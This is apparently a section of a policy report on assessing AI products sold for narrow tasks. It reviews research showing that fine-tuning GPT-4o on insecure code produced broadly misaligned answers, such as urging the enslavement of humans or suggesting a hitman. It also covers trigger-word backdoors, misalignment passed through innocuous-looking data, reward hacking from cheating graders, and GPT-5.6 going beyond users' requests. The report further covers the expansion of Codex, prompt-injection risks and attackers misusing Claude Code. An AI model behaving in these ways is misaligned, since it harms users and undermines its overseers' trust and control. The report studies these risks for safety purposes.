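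Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. They also asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers, had GPT-4o score each one for harm, and filtered out the incoherent ones.

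The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested hiring a hitman to a user who complained about their husband.

Betley and colleagues used three comparison groups to look for the cause of the broad misbehavior. Models trained in the same way on secure code did not develop it, so training on code wasn't enough to produce it. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not develop the behavior when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for such code, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code made the difference. Models in the third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply but did not show the same broad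 misbehavior.

The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. A developer who only counted refusals might approve a model that gives dangerous advice to people who asked for nothing harmful. Tests that rely heavily on refusals, like Microsoft's for MAI-Thinking-1, have this weakness, which is a point in favor of the conversation tests that OpenAI ran on Codex-Max.

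The behavior can also be hard to find. It was stronger when a question resembled the training examples, so some models that seemed fine in ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers when they had to write their replies as Python code. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Stopping training early didn't look like a reliable fix, because coding skill and misalignment developed on different schedules.

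### Replications and disputes

Other groups have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. They have also found it after training models on examples of cheating a grader. This case is the most relevant to coding products, because developers often reward coding models for passing automated tests. But *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* cites work in which the effect appeared only when insecure examples made up at least 75% of the training data, and in which a small amount of later training on good examples greatly reduced it.

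The effect is less uniform than the headline rates suggest. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which insecure-code training produced the effect in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families only in versions specialized for coding. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen datasets, found no clear relationship between the effect and model size, whereas Betley and colleagues had seen higher rates in OpenAI's stronger models. It also found that two models with similar overall rates could behave quite differently, and that a model with a low rate could still show a large shift in one behavior, such as deception.

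Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret in these experiments. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless preferences, such as tastes in art or music, and asked them the same eight questions. On one dataset, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, more than the 4% that another study had found after training on insecure code. Either very mild oddities in the data are enough to cause the effect, or the test produces some false alarms. Much higher rates, such as 50%, are much harder to dismiss as false alarms.

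In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers evened out a difference in length between the good and bad examples. The misalignment itself was still reproducible, though conclusions about how long it lasts were fragile.

Researchers also disagree about what causes this misalignment. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a villainous persona, which training on insecure code brings out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on a set of internal patterns that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking those patterns during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced rates of up to 45.4%.

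Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation and treat the effect as ordinary generalization from the training data. They measured how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations were from the training examples inside the original model. The farther a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data in a different format, without changing its content, cut misalignment by about half on average. Removing a "misalignment direction" found in an insecure-code model from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model worse.

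Li and colleagues' account is more useful to a developer because it offers a way to predict which topics a new round of training will affect before the training is run. Their scores came from an AI judge whose ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters, at about 0.6. The persona account may still hold for some datasets, since Li and colleagues found similar internal directions in models trained on advice or ordinary chat.

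Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers deleted any sequence containing a number with a sinister association, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A company that trains a small, specialized product on a larger model's output therefore can't rely on reading that output to check what the product will learn.

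These experiments don't show that a typical coding or medical product is misaligned. Training on secure code did not cause misalignment, and most companies try to train on good examples. But nobody involved expected training on insecure code to cause it, which is a reason to test a fine-tuned product's behavior outside its own field.

### Tools that stay narrow

A narrow tool can be dangerous even if its abilities don't extend to other fields. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reported using their own software to design toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 candidates that they predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents, and others appeared to be new. The scientists made none of the molecules, so the study did not test whether they would work as predicted.

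That software had narrow capabilities and acted only as its users directed. It couldn't hold a conversation or pursue a plan, yet it had produced ideas for chemical weapons. Its usual purpose didn't prevent this, because knowing which molecules are poisonous helps people find them as well as avoid them.

Biologists now have many specialized AI tools. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, call these tools "narrow but highly capable" and warn that they could help at several stages of developing a biological weapon. In 2025 the think tank and the research organization RAND produced a Global Risk Index of such tools. The index drew on more than 1,000 tools, including several dozen state-of-the-art ones with some bearing on weapons. RAND's follow-up project, the *Risk Index Observatory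 (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, gives as examples tools that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate, because someone could misuse them to make a pathogen that evades immunity.

An index like this ranks tools by their potential for misuse. It can't show that anyone can carry out an attack, but it can help officials decide which tools to examine first. In *Global Risk Index*, a talk about the index, Zakaria (2026) described biological tools as a different kind of threat from language models. For example, refusal training makes little sense for a tool that takes one protein sequence and returns another, since the user never has to state an aim.

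The main reply is that an attacker with a design would still have to obtain materials, produce the agent and make it work outside a computer. Lack of expertise has historically held such attempts back. This reply is strong against the claim that a single narrow tool could turn a novice into a bioterrorist. It is weaker when the attacker is a trained team with a laboratory, which may lack only the design.

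Codex-Max's virology score suggests that general models may also help with the practical skills the reply relies on. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, considers the risks of combining general agents with specialized tools. An agent that could run a difficult tool for someone who doesn't understand it would remove an obstacle that people assessing each product separately might assume is still there.

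Experts disagree about how much the barriers to bioterrorism still protect people. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes those barriers as falling. *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, RAND's report on a 2025 workshop with about 25 experts, is less definite. It says the scientific and policy communities don't fully understand how much harm frontier models could enable in biology.

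Work on safeguards has lagged behind work on measuring the risk, according to *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025). A RAND report of August 2026 proposed nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets, disrupting access to the materials for a weapon, and improving detection, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Controls on materials make particular sense if the obstacles to building a weapon are real, because they strengthen those obstacles even if no one has settled how dangerous each tool is. Restricting the tools has a greater downside, since the same tools contribute to new medicines.

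### What this means for the four claims

A narrow stated purpose gives a developer little reason to drop tests outside the product's field, because emergent misalignment appeared outside the field of training. The toxic-molecule exercise also shows that users can redirect even a specialized tool.

The claim that a product has only narrow capabilities is believable for a model trained only on specialized data, but the toxic-molecule software was also narrow and still proposed nerve agents. For a product built on a general model, even brief further training can make earlier test results out of date. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, a few hours of training on mathematics raised a programming score by 24 points.

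The experiments provide the least evidence about the claim that a product has low autonomy. Mathematics training raised a planning score, but a model that plans well on a test may still need a person's approval before it acts.

The correlations between benchmarks give the "below the frontier" label some support. A language model that trails in most fields probably trails in an untested one too, although a correlation of 0.68 allows many exceptions. The label means very little for a protein-design model, because its rank among chatbots has no bearing on how well it designs proteins.

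## How products sold for one task are used

OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025 as an agent for software engineering. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Codex* (2025), it could write features, fix bugs and answer questions about a customer's code. Each task usually took one to thirty minutes and ran in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers, without internet access. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI let users switch internet access on.

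On 2 June 2026, OpenAI announced that Codex was "no longer just a coding tool" (*Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by then, and about 20% of them were knowledge workers, such as analysts, marketers and bankers. OpenAI was open about the change, but it's harder to establish whether the safety checks kept up with it.

### Who uses Codex and for what

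Later that month, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reported usage data for individuals on personal plans, people on business plans, and OpenAI's own workers. The researchers used automated classifiers instead of reading messages themselves. One labeled each request as typical of a developer, a general knowledge worker or a personal user, and each user got their most frequent label over 30 days. Another sorted requests by the result the user wanted, such as working code or a data analysis.

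The researchers checked the first classifier by comparing its labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees. It labeled more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as knowledge workers. These are fairly easy cases, and a product manager who writes some code would be harder to classify.

Software work was the largest part of usage in all three groups. OpenAI's staff also used Codex for research, planning, recruiting and sales. Yet in May, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, had said that most tasks in Codex were now non-coding, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). Both could be right, because the study counts much of engineers' non-coding work, such as managing code repositories and configuring applications, as software work. Sottiaux estimated that engineers spend only 20–30% of their time coding.

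The figures for non-developers also differ. The study's non-developer job categories add up to about 38% of individual users and 30% of business users, while the company's figure is 20%. The two counts may use different definitions.

All of these numbers come from OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. The lead author, Drew Johnston (not Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project), works there, and two of the academics contributed as paid contractors. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that Codex is useful to everyone. But a company that wanted to keep a "coding" label would have reason to hide these figures, so they're fairly good evidence that the label is no longer accurate.

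### Large multiples from a small base

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among individuals, 189-fold in outside organizations and 12-fold within OpenAI.

Codex was less than three months old at the start of that period, and OpenAI was selling it to programmers, so few other people used it. Suppose it had 1,000 users who weren't developers and 50,000 who were. If non-developers grew 137-fold and developers grew 20-fold, Codex would have 137,000 non-developers and a million developers. It would have gained about seven times as many developers as non-developers.

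The researchers' labeling method may also have inflated the multiples. They labeled each person for the whole period based on their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Anyone who tried Codex in August 2025 and gave up before the spring would have no label, so they may be missing from the starting count.

Fewer than 1% of individuals who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex. The share was 17.3% among business users and close to 100% among OpenAI's staff.

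OpenAI's staff know the models well, get training, and can use Codex without limits. Johnston and colleagues warn that this group doesn't represent an ordinary organization. But unusual users can be more informative than average ones for a safety assessment, because they show what the product does when cost and inexperience don't limit its use.

User counts from after June are harder to interpret. By late September, Codex and a newer product, ChatGPT Work, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) had already criticized OpenAI in July for combining the two products' users and not explaining whom it counted as active. The total doesn't show how many people still use Codex mainly to write software.

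### Longer tasks and autonomy

Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI. They used a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For requests estimated to take more than an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

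These figures measure the share of users who made at least one long request, so they rise when people make more requests. If 1% of all requests are that long, someone who makes two requests a month has a 2% chance of making a long one, and someone who makes thirty has a 26% chance. Heavier use could therefore produce a rise as large as the one OpenAI reported even if the typical request got no harder. Requests probably did get harder, since the models improved, but these figures can't separate that effect from heavier use.

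An agent might finish a day's human work in twenty minutes, so human working time also doesn't show how long an agent runs unsupervised. The study has more direct measures of unsupervised time. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% recently ran it for about 71 hours or more a day, a figure that exceeds 24 hours because the researchers added up the time of agents working in parallel. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never had two agents running at once during the week studied.

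In the same week, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex involved an external tool, compared with 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT. So Codex takes more actions than a chatbot does, and some people give it a lot of work. But a claim of low autonomy depends on how often Codex stopped to ask for approval and whether anyone checked the result, and none of these figures measures either.

### What changed

The original Codex model was a version of o3, a general model, so it had broad abilities from the start. Sottiaux traced the spread of non-coding use to GPT-5 and especially GPT-5.2, which handled long tasks more reliably. His team also gave Codex access to documents and notes because it needed that context to write better code, and then found that it could help with other office work.

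In April 2026, OpenAI greatly expanded what Codex could do with an update called *Codex for (almost) everything*. Codex could now operate apps on a user's Mac with its own cursor, remember preferences, and connect to other services through more than 90 new plugins. It could also schedule its own future work and automatically resume a task over days or weeks.

OpenAI marketed Codex more explicitly to office workers in June, when its *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) introduced plugins for jobs such as sales and investment banking. In July the company merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent built on Codex technology for office tasks. By then more than a million people were using Codex for work outside software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

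The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) also credits free usage allowances and expensive advertising for the growth in users. So much changed in a few months that usage data can't show how much each change contributed. The order of events is still suggestive, because by Sottiaux's account people were using Codex for other work months before OpenAI advertised it to bankers.

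### Which changes should prompt a new assessment

A new model clearly should, because its dangerous capabilities may be greater and its behavior may be different.

New tools and permissions should too, even if the model stays the same. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injection (malicious instructions in the text a model reads) well when attackers typed the instructions into the chat, but that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content. The offline Codex of May 2025 could encounter such instructions only in the code and software its user supplied, whereas a Codex that reads email can encounter them in a message from anyone.

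Memory and self-scheduling deserve particular attention because they affect long-range autonomy. In the Hugging Face breach, agents continued one another's work from notes. A single agent that remembers its work and schedules its own runs could do much the same alone.

When a company markets a model for a new use, it has reason to revisit any decision that relied on the old marketing, such as OpenAI's decision to discount the conversation tests for Codex-Max. It doesn't need to repeat a virology test just because the marketing changed, since the model's abilities are the same. New marketing can also make a product high-risk under EU law, for example if a company starts selling a coding agent to rank job applicants.

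A safeguard that relies on users can weaken when new users arrive, even if the product doesn't change. At Codex's launch, OpenAI wrote that it was essential for users to review all the code it produced. A year later, Sottiaux told an audience that they didn't need to understand how Codex did its work. Within OpenAI, engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex, and some of those staff presumably can't review code well. A developer whose product attracts users like these should repeat any test of whether reviewers catch serious errors.

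A product that gains users mostly needs more monitoring. If one user in a million attempted something dangerous each week, there would be 5 attempts a week among 5 million users and 35 among 35 million. The company would have seven times as many attempts to catch, even though the model was no more capable.

### What OpenAI published as Codex expanded

OpenAI launched Codex with an addendum to the o3 system card (OpenAI, 2025). The addendum described a coding agent without internet access. OpenAI's later coding models also had system cards. The April 2026 post about the expansion doesn't mention a new safety assessment, but a week later OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which has sections on accidental destruction of data and on the model asking users for confirmation while it operates a computer.

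OpenAI published its next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on the day ChatGPT Work launched. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology. It reported that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The largest model scored 0.83 on a test of avoiding damage to users' data, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88.

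That model scored 0.98 on asking for confirmation before financial transactions and 0.93 on a more general test of confirmations. If 0.93 is the share of cases it handled correctly, and the cases are independent, it would handle ten in a row correctly only about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰), so small failure rates matter more when a product runs for days.

OpenAI published new assessments while Codex was expanding, and they covered some of the risks of the broader product, but they were mostly assessments of models. In August, OpenAI issued another card because it had updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, even though Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. Recent entries in OpenAI's index, *Deployment safety*, are also mostly organized by model. The April and June posts announcing the new tools don't mention a test of memory, self-scheduling and plugins working together, though OpenAI may have run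 one.

OpenAI has assessed an agent as a product before, in its system card for ChatGPT agent. It took a precautionary approach to the agent's biological risks without definitive evidence that the agent had reached the High level. A similar card for the April version of Codex could have covered whether an agent that resumes work on its own still follows its instructions a week later.

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise not to deploy Codex-Max in a general-purpose chat application. Merging Codex into ChatGPT didn't break the promise, because ChatGPT Work launched on GPT-5.6 rather than Codex-Max.

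### Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic also extended its coding agent, Claude Code, to office work. It released Claude Code as a command-line program in February 2025 and as a web product that October, then added the office version, Cowork, in 2026. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* calls the two products the first agentic tools to attract large numbers of non-coders.

*OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (虎嗅网, 2026) observes that Anthropic expanded into separate products while OpenAI folded Codex into ChatGPT. If office workers move to Anthropic's Cowork, Claude Code's usage data could look more like that of a pure coding tool, even as the technology behind it spreads to more kinds of work. To track that spread, a regulator would have to follow the underlying model across all the products that use it.

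Axios also reports that Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor, asked Claude Code to update a five-year-old paper on voting by mail. The agent gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper with little prompting. A graduate student Hall hired to audit the work found that the agent had missed some data and coded some incorrectly. Hall concluded that the agent needed close oversight from somebody with PhD-level skills, and most office workers won't have such a person available.

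Anthropic's reports of misuse involve Claude Code's original purpose, coding. In August 2025 the company reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the product to attack about thirty targets, that the AI did most of the work, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. The group had passed off its requests as legitimate security testing.

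In both cases the attackers used a coding agent to write and run code, so comparing its stated purpose with its actual use might have found nothing wrong. A classifier that sorts requests by the result the user wants could easily label parts of such an attack as software testing. These reports prove that misuse happens but not how common it is, because Anthropic can report only the cases it detects.

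### Products that stayed narrow

Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, published in 2023, is durably limited to one task. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding its predictions back in produces a forecast of up to ten days. People can use the forecast for farming, shipping or war, but the model can't write an email or a burglary plan.

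GraphCast was trained only on weather records, and it accepts and returns only grids of numbers. To make it do office work, its developer would have to train a different model. Extending Codex to office work took OpenAI much less effort, because Codex already ran on a general model and mostly needed better access to people's files and apps. A decent quick test of whether a product's capabilities are narrow is how much its developer would have to rebuild to give it a second task.

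Transcription is a slightly less clear case because the output is text. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, transcribes speech and can translate it into English. It sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke, but it can't answer a user's questions. Some medical companies have built tools on it to transcribe conversations between doctors and patients. Whisper's abilities stayed about the same, but the setting is more sensitive, which is a reason to check its accuracy in clinics.

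A transcription product could lose this protection without changing its name. If the developer replaced the speech model with a general model that also accepts audio, and instructed it to transcribe, customers might notice only better punctuation. Someone might then get the new model to do other things. Any exemption should end when the developer replaces the original model.

### What usage data miss

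Usage data are useful for refuting a claim about a product's purpose. If a fifth of a coding product's users aren't software developers, the product's maker can't assume that everyone is using it to write software. The data are much less useful for ruling out a catastrophic capability, because few users would look for one.

Suppose 50 of Codex's 5 million users wanted help with a weapon. A random 0.1% sample, like the one used for the figures on long tasks, would have about a 95% chance of including none of them. The real sample would probably be even less likely to include any, because it covered only people who let OpenAI train on their data, and somebody planning an attack has good reason to refuse.

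Safeguards also make use a less reliable guide to what a model can do. OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Harmful use could therefore fall even as models become more capable of assisting it.
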